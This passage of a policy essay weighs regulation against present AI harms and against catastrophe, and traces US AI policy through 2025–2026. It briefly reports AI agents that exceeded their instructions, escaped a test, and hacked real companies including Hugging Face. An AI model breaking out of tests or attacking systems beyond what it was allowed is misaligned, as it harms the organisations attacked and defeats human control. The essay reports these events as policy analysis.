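Ball calls the risks of AI very real, and lists disinformation, job losses, energy use and help with biological weapons among them. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks regulation built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the hard work of governing today's technology. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a milder version of the argument. It supports the 2025 Paris summit's shift of attention away from existential risk, because resources are limited and more urgent problems should get most of them. But it also argues that it is crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general.

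A legislature has limited time, and an agency that hires a virologist can't spend the same salary on an expert in consumer fraud. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes two camps that want regulation, one concerned with discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, the other with catastrophe, and argues that they could cooperate. How much they compete for time and money depends on the regulatory measure.

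| Measure | Against present harms | Against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can find discrimination or dangerous advice | Can find hacking ability or agents that exceed their instructions |
| Incident reporting | Can reveal a new kind of fraud early | Can reveal an escape from a test |
| Securing computer networks | Stops ordinary criminals | Slows attacks by AI agents |
| Rules on automated hiring | Reduce discrimination | Little use |
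| Limits on training large models | Little immediate use | Delay dangerous abilities |

The pace of progress hardly matters for securing a hospital's network. Criminals already attack hospitals, so the work may pay for itself even if AI never improves again. The pace matters a great deal for the measure in the last row, because nearly all of its benefit depends on dangerous models arriving fairly soon. The two camps compete most over the measures whose value depends most on forecasts.

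Shared measures still need careful design. An auditor who looks for racial bias in lending decisions needs different skills and data from one who tests whether a model can hack into a bank. A law that gives auditors access to models could support both kinds of audit, but they would compete for funding again if the budget paid for only one.

*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to stop debating dates and choose measures that make sense on any forecast. Its example is the pause in AI development that the campaign group PauseAI wants. A pause might prevent a catastrophe whether the danger is two years away or twenty, but it also delays useful products, and the longer it has to last, the greater the loss. Patching software is much easier to justify on any forecast, because it would be worthwhile even if the forecast proved wrong.

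### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States offers a rough test of whether the belief that progress had stalled drove policy. If it did, policy should have changed direction when the belief weakened. In August 2025 Sacks dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off, and Krishnan called imminent AGI effectively disproven. By September 2026 new models had far surpassed GPT-5, and agents had broken into real companies.

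The administration set its policy direction before either official's statement. An executive order of January 2025, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". An action plan with nearly a hundred federal measures to speed up AI followed in July, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, so disappointment with that model can't explain why the administration chose this course.

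Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The reasons officials gave against a slowdown in September 2026 had little to do with a plateau in progress. In KNBA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump says the warnings are exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. Both appeals to a race make more sense if AI is advancing quickly, since a stalled technology would hardly be worth racing for.

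Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in May but still co-chaired the president's science council. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him replying that Amodei and Altman should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models worried them. He said they already had a motive to do so, because they would face heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also suspected that they were calling for regulation to protect their market position. A year earlier he had described five companies competing closely with nobody in sole control, but now he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they were the ones setting the frontier.

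He had changed his account of the market but not his opposition to government intervention. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls the fears a panic and the risks manageable, and warns that China would race ahead if America paused. That warning is hard to reconcile with telling the two leading American companies to slow down, since China could catch up just as easily during a voluntary slowdown. His point about liability is better, but a company can't pay for more damage than its assets cover, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the worst disasters.

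New abilities did affect some specific measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says earlier drafts had set 90 days. In explaining the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote that models could now find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, two of the order's tasks, prioritising the defence of national security and military systems, were due within 30 days.

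After the summer's incidents, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking in unintended ways. The auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended. This test suits the problem of runaway agents, but it could miss a lending program designed to discriminate.

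The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the order's stated reason is that the most advanced systems have moved beyond what the old term meant. An adviser to the administration had earlier said that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproven, but the new official name implies that AI has already gone beyond AGI. The administration still opposed strict regulation.

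On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and that leading would help America deal with them. Leading is a serious answer to the danger of a hostile government getting the best AI first. But it does little to prevent accidents, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company in the lead.

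This history suggests that the belief in stalled progress supported a policy the administration already preferred, and that officials found other reasons for the policy when that belief weakened. This evidence is limited because public reasons may not be the real ones, and policy might have become stricter in 2025 if GPT-5 had impressed more people. Still, it counts against the idea that giving catastrophic risk less priority automatically frees attention for present harms. TVW reports that Trump also signed orders to limit state regulation of the industry, and such orders can block rules against discrimination or fraud as easily as rules against catastrophe.

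Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same progress. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving. She and the president both think AI is advancing very fast, but disagree about whether the greater danger is losing control of it or losing the race. Clayton's group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures, which would be useful at any pace of progress.
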